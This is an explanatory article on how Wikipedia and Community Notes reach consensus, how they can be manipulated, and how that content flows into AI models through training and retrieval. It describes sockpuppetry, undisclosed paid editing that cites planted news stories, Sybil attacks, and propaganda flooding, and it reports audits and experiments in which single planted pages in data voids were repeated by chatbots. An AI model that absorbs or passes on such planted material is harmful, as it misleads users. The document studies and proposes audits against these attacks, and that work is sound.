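# Crowd-verified knowledge, coordinated manipulation and AI: how to judge and use sources such as Wikipedia and Community Notes

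## What crowd-verified knowledge is and where AI systems use it

A crowd-verified source is a text or verdict that many volunteers have written, checked or rated under public rules. The best-known example is Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia founded in 2001 that volunteers now write in more than 300 languages. A newer one is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) attach short corrections or explanations to other people's posts. No editor-in-chief or expert panel approves what readers see on either one. The two other main ways for platforms to correct false claims at scale are to pay professional fact-checkers or to enforce their own rules, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

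Crowd-verified sources matter for AI because developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. A model that draws on an accurate article can give people accurate information, but if somebody has distorted the article, the model may repeat the distortion to people who never see the page, its edit history or the editors' arguments about it.

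### Two ways for a crowd to reach a result

Wikipedia's volunteers work on one shared text, and almost anyone can change an article. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit has "presumed consensus" until another editor disputes it or reverts it (restores the previous text). The editors in dispute should then try a compromise wording and, if that fails, discuss the matter on the article's talk page. If they still disagree, they can ask for outside help through a third opinion (where exactly two people disagree), a noticeboard or a formal request for comment. Editors are supposed to weigh the quality of the arguments, judged by Wikipedia's rules on sourcing and neutrality, rather than count votes, so "I just don't like it" carries no weight however many people write it. Administrators can block people who misbehave, but they do not decide what an article should contain.

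The process ends when no objections remain or when the remaining ones are poorly supported. Unanimity is welcome but rare. If a discussion ends without agreement, the article usually keeps the wording it had before the dispute, although editors usually remove contested claims about living people.

Under Wikipedia's policy of presumed consensus, a sentence that forty editors argued over for a month and one that nobody has read since its author wrote it both count as "consensus". A reader can't tell from the article's text which is which.

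On Community Notes, a contributor writes a note on a post, other contributors rate how helpful it is, and a formula uses the ratings to decide whether to show that note. X says a note is shown if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The formula is a bridging algorithm, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with each other instead of counting votes. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's designers explained that they chose not to simply add up the ratings partly because X publishes both the code and the data. With a plain count, an attacker could work out exactly how many accounts to create.

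An edit to Wikipedia normally appears at once and stays until somebody objects, while a Community Note stays hidden until enough people have endorsed it. Wikipedia is therefore likely to fail mostly by leaving errors up where nobody is looking, and Community Notes by holding back good notes that never gather support from both sides.

Other companies have adopted the second design. Meta's version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads is based on X's and uses the same open-source algorithm (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the feature is fully live only in the United States, where it has replaced professional fact-checking, and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries. A note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. It can disappear and reappear as ratings come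 in during its first two weeks, after which its status locks.

TikTok is piloting Footnotes, which also uses a bridging system. Nearly 80,000 American contributors had qualified when Presser (2025) announced in *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* that they could begin writing. TikTok kept its fact-checking programme as well. Google's variant is on YouTube, where a pilot began in 2024. YouTube said in *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* that paid outside evaluators, rather than a crowd, would rate the first notes and help train the system. The same evaluators assess YouTube's search results. YouTube opened note-writing to eligible viewers in November 2024.

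For a developer, the versions differ most in what outsiders can check. X releases the notes, the ratings and contributors' enrolment records. Meta and TikTok release nothing comparable, as researchers complained in a comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Outsiders therefore could not verify a reported figure of more than 250,000 contributors at Meta. Meta has said it is working out how best to share such information.

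### Three routes into an AI system

Developers can train AI models on crowd-verified material. They copy the pages, usually as a snapshot of a whole site, and train the model to predict the words. The model's parameters store what it retains, with no link back to the source page.

With retrieval, when a user asks a question, the system fetches documents, such as the current Wikipedia article, and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

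Developers can also train or test models on the crowd's verdicts, using them as labels that mark examples as accurate or misleading, or as helpful or unhelpful. X does something close to this in Community Notes. It lets AI systems write notes, which human contributors rate in the same way as any others. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that X expects these ratings to make the AI-written notes more accurate and less biased over time. By 2026, eight bots were writing half of all Community Notes, according to the headline of Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

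How long a bad edit does harm depends on how it reaches the AI system. Suppose a false sentence stays in an article for one hour. If the system retrieves the article to answer questions, the sentence can mislead only people who ask during that hour, or a little longer if the system keeps stored copies. If the article is used as training text, the sentence will most likely have no effect, because the snapshot was taken at some other time. But if the snapshot did include the sentence, volunteers can no longer correct that copy, and the error may last as long as the model does. A false label can teach a model a wrong standard as well as a wrong fact.

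### Kinds of manipulation

In vandalism, the crudest attack, somebody deliberately damages a page with jokes, insults, nonsense or an invented fact. Much of it is obvious, and bots and patrolling volunteers revert it, the bots often faster than any person could. Text that reads like ordinary encyclopedia prose is harder to deal with.

Some of that text comes from paid editing, where a person writes or changes an article for a client. Wikipedia tolerates this if the editor discloses it and follows the other rules. The experts Miller, Smith and colleagues interviewed for *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* named undisclosed paid editing as one of their main worries. One interviewee described a common method in which the paid editor first pays a low-quality news site to run an article, then cites that article on Wikipedia to support the client's claim. A reader who follows the footnote will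 find that the source does match the claim. The interviewees were few and, according to the study, not a representative sample of editors, so their accounts are better evidence of how the method works than of how often editors use it.

A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that the same person or organisation runs while posing as separate people. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy permits second accounts for purposes such as privacy, security on public computers or running a bot. It forbids using them to deceive, for instance by faking support for a position, getting round a block, or arguing the opposing side badly so that it loses. The policy also covers meatpuppetry, which is recruiting real friends or colleagues to open accounts and back one side.

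Canvassing means drawing people into a discussion in a way that biases it. Editors may post a neutral notice of a dispute, which the consensus policy encourages, but they may not alert only people likely to agree with them.

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain weight in a system that gives each identity a say. A sockpuppet is the same idea on a smaller scale, and IFTAS's *Sock Puppet*, a glossary entry for people who moderate online communities, lists the two as related terms. In a rating system, fake accounts only have to rate, so they never have to write anything that a human might find suspicious. Platforms therefore try to make each identity harder to obtain. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it ignores a contributor's ratings until there are ten of them.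 These rules would stop somebody in a hurry, but they would do less against an organisation that can open its accounts this year and use them next year.

Miller and colleagues also describe slower methods. An attacker can work in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist, or in a language edition with so few editors that nobody is likely to object. The most ambitious attackers can make years of useful edits, win the community's trust and stand for administrator. This can lead to governance capture, where a small group controls the administrator roles and the rules, and can therefore change what the system allows.

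Coordinated manipulation means people or accounts acting together, usually without saying so, to move a crowd's result towards a chosen outcome. Not everything on this list fits that definition, since a bored teenager who vandalises a page, for example, is acting alone. Organised efforts can also be legitimate. A museum employee may edit from an account that names the museum and the role, and a patients' group can post its objections and sources on a talk page under its own name and leave other editors to weigh them. Both want a particular result, but other editors can see that and allow for it. They can't if ten members of the same group pose as strangers who happen to agree, even if everything the ten add is true. Whether a result was manipulated depends on how it came about, so a developer has to check separately whether it is correct.

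Some hard cases fall in between, such as enthusiasts who read the same forum and edit alike without any plan. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that settles disputes over conduct, said in 2005 that when nobody can tell whether a party is one user with sockpuppets or several users with similar habits, the community may treat them as one user. This must be unfair to some honest people, but there is a mathematical reason for it.

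### Why a crowd can beat its members, and when it cannot

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what is now known as the jury theorem. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single voter.

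Take voters who are right 60% of the time. One alone is right 60% of the time, a majority of three about 65%, a majority of eleven about 75%. For 101 voters, the majority is correct when at least 51 of them are, which has probability

P = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

or about 98%. No voter has become any wiser. On average 60.6 of them are right, chance moves that number up or down by about five (one standard deviation), and so it seldom falls as low as 50. The individual mistakes point in different directions and largely cancel.

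Suppose 15 of the 101 agree to vote together for the wrong answer. The other 86 are as accurate and independent as before, but at least 51 of them must now be right for the majority to be right, and on average only 51.6 will be. The probability of a correct majority drops to about 60%, so the group does about as well as any one of its honest members. With 20 conspirators, the majority is right only about a third of the time.

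Some of this can happen without anyone lying. If the 15 are honest but all copy one member of their group, who is right 60% of the time like everyone else, the majority is right in about 84% of cases. Fake accounts added to the crowd do slightly less harm than converts from within it. If 15 fake accounts join 101 honest voters, the majority is right about two-thirds of the time.

This is why it makes sense to treat a cluster of like-minded accounts as one voice, and why the number of contributors is a poor measure of how much checking took place. In a typical month of 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote notes on X, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Yet the top 1% of writers produced almost a third of the notes rated helpful that year, and the top 7.5% produced half. This shows how few people choose what the crowd judges,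 but not that the verdicts lack independence, because many more people rate notes than write them.

Condorcet's model fits neither system exactly. Wikipedia's editors are not supposed to vote, and many of their disputes have more than two possible outcomes or no single correct one. Community Notes deliberately avoids simple majority rule. Both designs can be read as attempts to protect independence where a headcount would not, though how well they work is an empirical question. On Wikipedia, fifteen accounts that repeat one argument have made only one argument, and Community Notes' bridging algorithm gives little weight to support from people who always agree with each other.

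### What a developer has to decide

A developer who wants to use a crowd-verified source first needs to establish how much the model's answers depend on crowd-written text, and on which subjects. If the dependence is slight, the remaining questions hardly matter. If it is heavy, the developer needs to judge how the crowd reached its result. For a Wikipedia article, that means checking whether anyone contested the text, how reliably editors correct errors of that kind, and whether a burst of activity was an organised campaign or an ordinary quarrel. Excluding all text that editors have quarrelled over would remove most of the subjects people disagree about, and people ask chatbots about those subjects too. For Community Notes, the developer needs to know what the bridging formula rewards, how often it suppresses accurate notes, and whether accounts under common control can pass as opponents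 who have come to agree.

The developer must then choose between the latest text and an older version that has survived some scrutiny. The developer also needs a policy on contributions that AI systems wrote, because a model's own mistake could otherwise reappear in its sources and look like independent confirmation. Finally, the developer must decide how much weight to give the source, from letting it settle an answer by itself to using it only to find the references it cites.

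## Measuring how far crowd-written text shapes a model's answers

The simplest way to measure a model's dependence on Wikipedia is to count how much of its training text comes from it. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because the companies keep their data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so the best public figures come from them.

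### Wikipedia's share of the training text

The institute drew Olmo 3's main training text from Dolma 3, a pool of 9.97 billion documents. According to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), 6.67 million of these (0.067%) come from Wikipedia and its sister site for textbooks, Wikibooks. These entries are shorter than the pool's average document, so they make up only 0.04% of its tokens (the words and pieces of words into which developers split text), or 3.69 billion out of 9.31 trillion.

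Developers rarely use such a pool exactly as it stands. They repeat the sources they value and leave out parts of others. The effective weight of a source is

*w* = *r* × *n* / *T*,

where *n* is the length of the source in tokens, *r* is the average number of times each of those tokens appears in the training run, and *T* is the length of the whole run.

Repetition used to increase Wikipedia's weight substantially. The data card for Dolma 1.7, an earlier version of the same collection, is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which the developers sampled twice for a mix of 1,715 billion tokens, so *w* = 2 × 3.7 / 1,715, or 0.43%. For Olmo 3 they used only 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion tokens, which makes *r* 0.68, and the mix had grown to 5,930 billion. Wikipedia's weight therefore fell to 0.042%, about a tenth of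 what it had been. In the same mix, the developers repeated a collection of mathematical web pages four and a half times.

*SwaFlow* (November 2026), a suite of experimental language models, used the same mix. Its training run of two trillion tokens covers only about 0.3 of the Wikipedia text. Commercial developers may still give Wikipedia extra weight, but we can no longer safely assume that all developers do.

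Some text that originates with Wikipedia's editors reaches a model under other labels. After the main run, Olmo 3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, in a stage called midtraining. Reading-comprehension exercises that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages made up 3% of this material. The developers kept the exercises because adding them in trial runs raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points. Wikipedia-derived text therefore had about 70 times the weight in midtraining that it had in the main run. Dolma 1.7 also contained 4.6 billion tokens of web pages that Wikipedia articles cite, more than the articles themselves contain, so someone who gets a bad source into a footnote may also get it into the training data. The general web crawl makes up three quarters of Olmo 3's main mix and presumably includes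 many pages that copy or paraphrase Wikipedia.

The use of Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, has changed in a similar way. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first release of the collection, in which Reddit supplied 89 billion of 3,059 billion tokens, about twenty times as much as Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Olmo 3's main mix has no separate Reddit source, but 5.9% of the midtraining text consisted of quiz questions a model had made from Reddit discussions.

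A source's overall weight is a poor guide to how much any particular answer depends on it. Thousands of pages give the date of the French Revolution, so a model would know it without Wikipedia. For a village or a medium-sized company, the Wikipedia article may be the only substantial page. Models probably depend most on Wikipedia for subjects like these, where few editors are likely to be watching.

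For systems that search the web, a developer can also count how often answers link to Wikipedia or Reddit. The result depends heavily on what people ask, so the developer's own logs are a better guide than an average from another product. When an answer visibly draws on a page, it usually links to it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, put test pages online and checked whether chatbots used them. The answer used the page and linked to it in 28.6% of cases, and used it without a link in only 1.0%. But chatbots retrieve far more pages than they cite. In another part of the study, ChatGPT's search logs showed 229 cited pages and 9,358 that were retrieved but not cited. Some of the uncited pages may also have influenced the answers, and a count of links would miss them.

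### Tracing 125 edits about animal welfare

In *Small edits, large models* (2026), Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck tried to trace the influence of particular Wikipedia edits on a model. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, had made 125 edits to 115 pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules. Gnauck belongs to the group, and all three researchers disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations.

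They used training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much a given training document changed a model's predictions. Both of their methods rely on gradients. A text's gradient is the set of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the text easier to predict.

The first method, TrackStar, gives a document a high score for a question if the two gradients point in similar directions, because training on the document would then also help with the question. Brazilek and colleagues took 36 passages from the campaign and paired each with a passage on another subject from the same article, such as the company's history. Using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, they ranked all 72 passages for each of 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. A random ranking would give campaign passages 50% of the top five places. They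 took 68% for the animal-welfare questions and 52% for the others.

The second method, MAGIC, uses an actual training run. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of texts. The set had 236 passages, half from the campaign and half taken at random from Wikipedia. They then worked backwards through the run to estimate how the model's error on each question would have changed without a given passage. They did this five times, with the passages in a different order each time. The ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions always came from the campaign, compared with between four and six of the ten for the other questions.

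As a check, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the campaign passages alone and another on the random passages alone. They compared the copies by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token. A lower score means the model predicts the text better. On animal-welfare text, the copy trained on campaign passages scored 8.4, the copy trained on random passages scored 12.4, and the original model scored 11.9.

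Brazilek and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the edits have "already shaped how frontier language models handle animal welfare topics", mainly because the comparison passages were about other topics. A question about cage-free eggs has more in common with a passage about cage-free eggs than with one about store locations, whoever wrote them. The rankings would probably have been much the same if the companies' press offices had written the animal-welfare sections. To isolate the campaign's contribution, the researchers would need animal-welfare text by other people as a control, which they list as future work.

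The fine-tuning check has the same weakness. The copy trained on animal-welfare text had 32% lower perplexity on that text than the copy trained on random Wikipedia text, but the second copy had nearly as large an advantage (29%) on random Wikipedia text. The researchers also appear to have tested each copy on the same passages they had trained it on. The abstract describes the animal-welfare test text as held out from training, but the methods section mentions no such split. If the passages were the same, the lower perplexity shows only that the model partly memorised them, as it would with almost any text.

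They also never asked a model to answer a question. The questions they list, such as "Restaurant F animal welfare", come without answers, so the scores seem to measure how well the model predicts a question's wording. They acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells its users.

Brazilek and colleagues estimate that a frontier model would dilute the edits only two to five times more than their own small-model set-up did. They divide the large model's 15 trillion training tokens by the small model's one trillion, then divide by nine because they assume that developers give Wikipedia triple weight and go through it three times. The result is 1.7, which they round up to the range of two to five. With Olmo 3's 0.68 passes in place of nine, the same calculation gives 22. The starting point is also doubtful, because campaign passages made up half of the documents in the runs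 that measured the effect of training, whereas all 115 articles together would be about one document in 34 million in Olmo 3's main mix. Poisoning experiments have shown that small amounts of planted text can sometimes steer a model, so such a tiny share could still have an effect, but someone would have to test for it at that scale.

A Wikipedia edit makes less difference if a model could have learned the same facts elsewhere, for example if the trade press also reported a supermarket's broken promise. This weakens their argument that the effect should be stronger because news reports, press releases and campaigners' own pages carry the same facts as the edits. A model trained on Wikipedia also may not have seen the edits at all. Olmo 3's direct copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so it contains nothing written later.

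A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same ordinary data, except that one would get the 115 articles as they stood before the campaign and the other would get them as they stood afterwards. The researchers would then ask both copies the same questions and compare the answers. Until somebody does this, the study is best read as showing that a model picks up what its training text contains on a subject, and that a passage's content affects how much it picks up. Passages with dates, named organisations and specific commitments ranked near the top more consistently than short statements of a politician's position. A developer with time to check only some recent edits might reasonably start with those that contain such details.

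### What chatbots repeat

An auditor can also question a chatbot directly, without examining its training data. The best-studied case concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Some Wikipedia articles have linked to these sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, although few people visit its sites.

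John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes leaked documents on Russian influence work that set out a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. Two audits from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether such efforts work.

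In March, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 5%. Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of "LLM grooming" (flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb it) and thought data voids a better explanation. The details of NewsGuard's scoring below come from The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

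| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13: five adapted from NewsGuard, three broad, five narrow |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 of 416 answers) |
| Other results | 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive | 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while rejecting the claim |

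Part of the gap must come from the choice of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. NewsGuard's ten chatbots also included Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which did worst in a broader NewsGuard audit later in 2025, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Mezha. Perplexity repeated false claims in 47% of cases and Pi in 57%, compared with 10% for Claude.

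The questions differed too. Every NewsGuard question concerned a story from the Pravda network, and Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters. Their own three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. All 34 citations came from five of their other ten questions.

The effect of scoring is harder to judge, because NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules. Its audit from the year before shows that scoring can matter. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false story, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer and 389 did neither, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. The failure rate is 27% if answers with disclaimers are excluded and 32% if they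 are included. Only the second rate fits the widely quoted figure of a third.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues is better documented but small. They put the 13 questions to four chatbots, running four sessions in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern. The 416 answers therefore cover only 13 questions. Their data also contain a pattern that neither grooming nor data voids explain well. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, but it supported a false claim only about twice. An auditor who counted only citations would therefore have wrongly singled out Copilot as the chatbot that most often supported false claims.

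Alyukov and colleagues argue for data voids on the grounds that successful grooming should show up across all kinds of question, whereas the Pravda citations appeared only on narrow ones. This is good evidence about where the risk lies, but weak evidence against deliberate seeding, because anyone who floods the web with articles will also have most success on questions that nobody else has covered. They accept that they can't exclude a campaign aimed at data voids, but doubt it in this case because the Pravda sites republish almost everything and don't concentrate on obscure subjects.

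Neither audit isolated the effect of training. The four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could all search the web, so a Pravda link shows that the system found the page that day. An auditor would have to switch search off to find out what a model had learned in training. Sadeghi, who led the NewsGuard audit, now explains the problem mainly by retrieval, and argues in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (2026) that repeating a claim across hundreds of domains raises the odds that a chatbot will find it. In NewsGuard's broader audit, the average rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year, which Sadeghi attributed to chatbots searching the web for answers to questions they would once have refused.

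By 2026, Guerra and colleagues had tested the idea directly. They made up 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that small aircraft are always red, published a single page about each, and asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Material from the planted page appeared in 31% of answers, including answers that warned the reader. Only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots cited or used came with a warning. Sceptical wording and the choice of chatbot made no large difference. The 31% figure applies only to people who already ask about the invented subject. Still, one page was often enough, so an attacker who finds or creates a data void does not need 3.6 million articles.

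Demos, a British think tank, audited five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that poses as a human rights group and is under EU sanctions. The researchers wrote prompts in English, French and German about 50 of the foundation's stories, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026). The models endorsed the story or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, discussed the subject without warning the reader about the source in 30.9%, and rejected the claim in some way in 52%. The failure rate is 16.6%, or 47.5% if a missing warning counts as a failure.

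In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the research, reports a sample of 3,000 answers, which is larger than that of the Harvard-published study. But the models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not the newest. OpenAI objected that it had since retired GPT-4.1 mini and had only ever offered it to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its finished product. These are fair objections to any conclusion about consumer chatbots. They matter less to a company that builds its own service on a raw model, because it has to supply the missing safeguards itself.

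Some developers already try to guard against grooming. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the model's training data. This is a sensible precaution even without proof that the material does harm, but blocking domains doesn't remove claims rewritten elsewhere, for instance in a Wikipedia article that cites a different site.

The experiments with data voids suggest that a sound Wikipedia article on an obscure subject gives a chatbot something better to retrieve than a propaganda page. But if somebody has distorted the article, the chatbot may have nothing else to check it against.

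### An audit that a developer could run

None of these audits measures how much a system depends on Wikipedia. A developer can measure this by changing what the system gets from Wikipedia and comparing the answers. For each question, the developer would collect answers under five conditions:

- with search switched off, to see what the model retained from training;
- with search on, but with Wikipedia and sites that copy it blocked;
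- with search on and a fixed copy of the Wikipedia article supplied;
- with the same copy, except that the developer has changed one fact in it;
- with the same copy, except that the developer has reworded that sentence and kept its meaning.

If the changed fact appears in the answers, the system is relying on the article for it. The reworded version is a control, because answers vary between runs even when nothing important has changed. The altered articles should exist only on the developer's own machines, since an error planted in the live encyclopedia would mislead readers and waste volunteers' time. The comparison doesn't show where the model learned what it retained. Finding that out would take the before-and-after training test.

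Real users' questions are the best starting point, since questions that copy an article's wording make the system more likely to retrieve that article. The developer should include both well-covered subjects and those where Wikipedia is almost the only source, and report results for the two groups separately. To estimate how many users are at risk, the developer should weight each group's results by how often people ask about those subjects. Some questions should also have a surprising but true answer. All 13 questions in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues concerned false claims, so a chatbot that said "no" to everything would have scored perfectly.

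Scorers should not know which condition an answer came from. They should record whether the answer asserts the claim, calls it disputed, rejects it or leaves it out. Separately, they should record whether it cites the source and whether any citation comes with a warning. Readers can then calculate the failure rate using their own definition of failure. The developer also needs to record the date, the exact model, and whether the test used the finished product or the raw model.

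Repeated runs add less information than their number suggests. Suppose an auditor asks *Q* questions *R* times each. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the total is worth only

*QR* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. Here *ρ* is the correlation between repeated answers, which is 1 if they are always identical and 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions. A small pilot is enough to estimate it:

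*ρ* = 1 − *d* / (2*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of answers with the fault in question and *d* is the share of repeated pairs that disagree.

In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot cited Pravda sites in 28 of 104 answers (*p* = 0.27), and repeated answers disagreed about 4% of the time, so *ρ* is about 0.9. With eight answers to each of 13 questions, the 104 answers carry only as much information as about 14 independent ones. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, and its repeated answers disagreed more often, 17% of the time. Its *ρ* is therefore about 0.27, and its 104 answers carry as much information as about 36 independent ones.

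To estimate a failure rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 320 independent answers, which means asking 320 different questions once each. If the system is as consistent as Copilot was, asking each question four times would reduce the number of questions needed only to about 300. If it is as variable as Gemini was, four runs would reduce that number to about 150. It therefore makes sense to start with a pilot of perhaps 30 questions, asked five times each, to see how much the answers vary. If they hardly vary, most of the remaining budget is better spent on new questions. A developer who wants separate rates for medicine and politics, or for English and Croatian, needs a set of this size for each.

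## How Wikipedia reaches a consensus and how well it corrects errors

Chatbots probably depend most on Wikipedia for subjects that few other pages cover, so the quality of their answers on those subjects depends on how well volunteers check one another's work. For example, an editor might add a sentence to a mining company's article saying that waste from the company's dam has poisoned a river, and cite a local newspaper. A second editor might think the newspaper is wrong and want the sentence removed.

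### What happens to a disputed edit

Before saving an edit, Wikipedia's software checks it against filters, which are rules that volunteers write to catch known kinds of abuse. Vaseva and Müller-Birn (2020), in *You Shall Not Publish*, examined the 954 filters that editors of the English Wikipedia had created by January 2019, of which 201 were active. One filter, meant to catch shouting, is triggered when a new user adds an all-capitals line to an article, with at least five capital letters in a row. A filter can tag an edit for review, warn the user or refuse to save the edit, although the guidelines reserve refusal for edits that practically every well-meaning editor would reject. The filters' managers kept 91 of the active ones secret, mainly so that persistent vandals couldn't evade them.

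Filters only match patterns, and they miss a lot. A German project on algorithms and society, reframe[Tech], describes a user who typed "I DON'T KNOW WHAT THIS IS" into an article about an American housing programme. The shouting filter, as Vaseva and Müller-Birn print it, would have let this through because no word in it has five letters. ClueBot NG, a bot that scores new edits with a machine-learning model, removed the text. It was the user's third offence, so the bot also reported the account for an administrator to block.

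The bot's operators have set it to be cautious. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* gives a limit of 0.1% on false positives (good edits that the bot wrongly reverts), at which it catches about 40% of vandalism. Under an older limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. If 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism, the bot now removes 2,000 of them, along with up to 95 good edits. Under the old limit, it would remove 2,750, along with up to 238 good edits. The operators have accepted 750 more missed cases of vandalism to spare about 140 honest contributors, some of whom might never have come back. In early figures on anti-vandalism bots from Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, people reversed about 10% of the bots' reverts, though some of those people must have been vandals restoring their own edits.

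The sentence about the river is grammatical and has a footnote, so the filters and the bot would probably miss it, and people would have to catch it. Some editors patrol the list of recent changes, often with Huggle, a program that lines up suspicious edits for them to undo. Others keep watchlists, which show them changes to the pages they care about. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a research task from 2025, separates this fast patrolling, which takes seconds to minutes, from slow patrolling, where an editor finds a problem by chance days or even years later. Patrollers may also prefer easy cases. Vaseva and Müller-Birn say some editors worry that leader boards for vandal-fighters reward the number of edits rejected and so discourage spending half an hour on a doubtful one.

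If the second editor does watch the article and reverts the sentence, the first can put it back. Between 8% and 10% of all reverts are themselves reverted, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline*. The English Wikipedia normally allows an editor no more than three reverts on a page in 24 hours, so the two soon have to use the talk page. There they argue about whether the newspaper supports the sentence, whether it is a reliable source and how much space the matter deserves. The editors who join the discussion decide the outcome. A request for comment, which usually stays open for about a month, brings in editors who had no part in the dispute, and one of them may close it by summing up which side had the better arguments under the rules.

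If two editors keep reverting each other, an administrator can protect the page, which limits who may edit it. *Policies and risk-mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (Fahy, Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025) describes the main levels. Semi-protection shuts out people without an account, as well as accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. Extended confirmed protection requires an account to be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. Administrators have wider powers on subjects that the Arbitration Committee has designated as contentious, including the results of national elections. These thresholds should work well against a crowd that arrives overnight from social media, but someone can still meet them by making 500 minor edits over a month.

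The last step is a binding decision by the Arbitration Committee, according to Wikipedia's page *Dispute resolution requests/ArbCom*. The committee could ban one of our editors for harassing the other, but it would not normally rule on whether the river is poisoned. *Content arbitration* (2005), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, reported that an arbitrator had proposed a separate committee for content disputes that year. Wikipedia still has no such committee, and nobody at any stage has the job of establishing what is true. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, also leaves content to the volunteers and steps in only rarely, for instance over legal orders or threats to somebody's safety.

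### Why editors argue about sources

Editors have rules about evidence instead. The neutrality policy says an article should represent the significant views in reliable published sources, in proportion to their prominence there. The verifiability policy says readers must be able to check that a claim comes from such a source. A third policy bans original research, so our two editors can't settle the matter by testing the water themselves. Fahy and colleagues note that these principles shift the focus of expertise from contributors to sources. This makes sense because anyone on the site can claim to be a hydrologist, and nobody can easily check whether it's true.

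Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a public list that rates frequently discussed sources from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated". They deprecate a source when they agree that it almost always fails the reliability guideline. Deprecated sources include the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and the American sites Infowars and Breitbart News. Editors may also blacklist a site, usually for spamming, and the software then blocks links to it.

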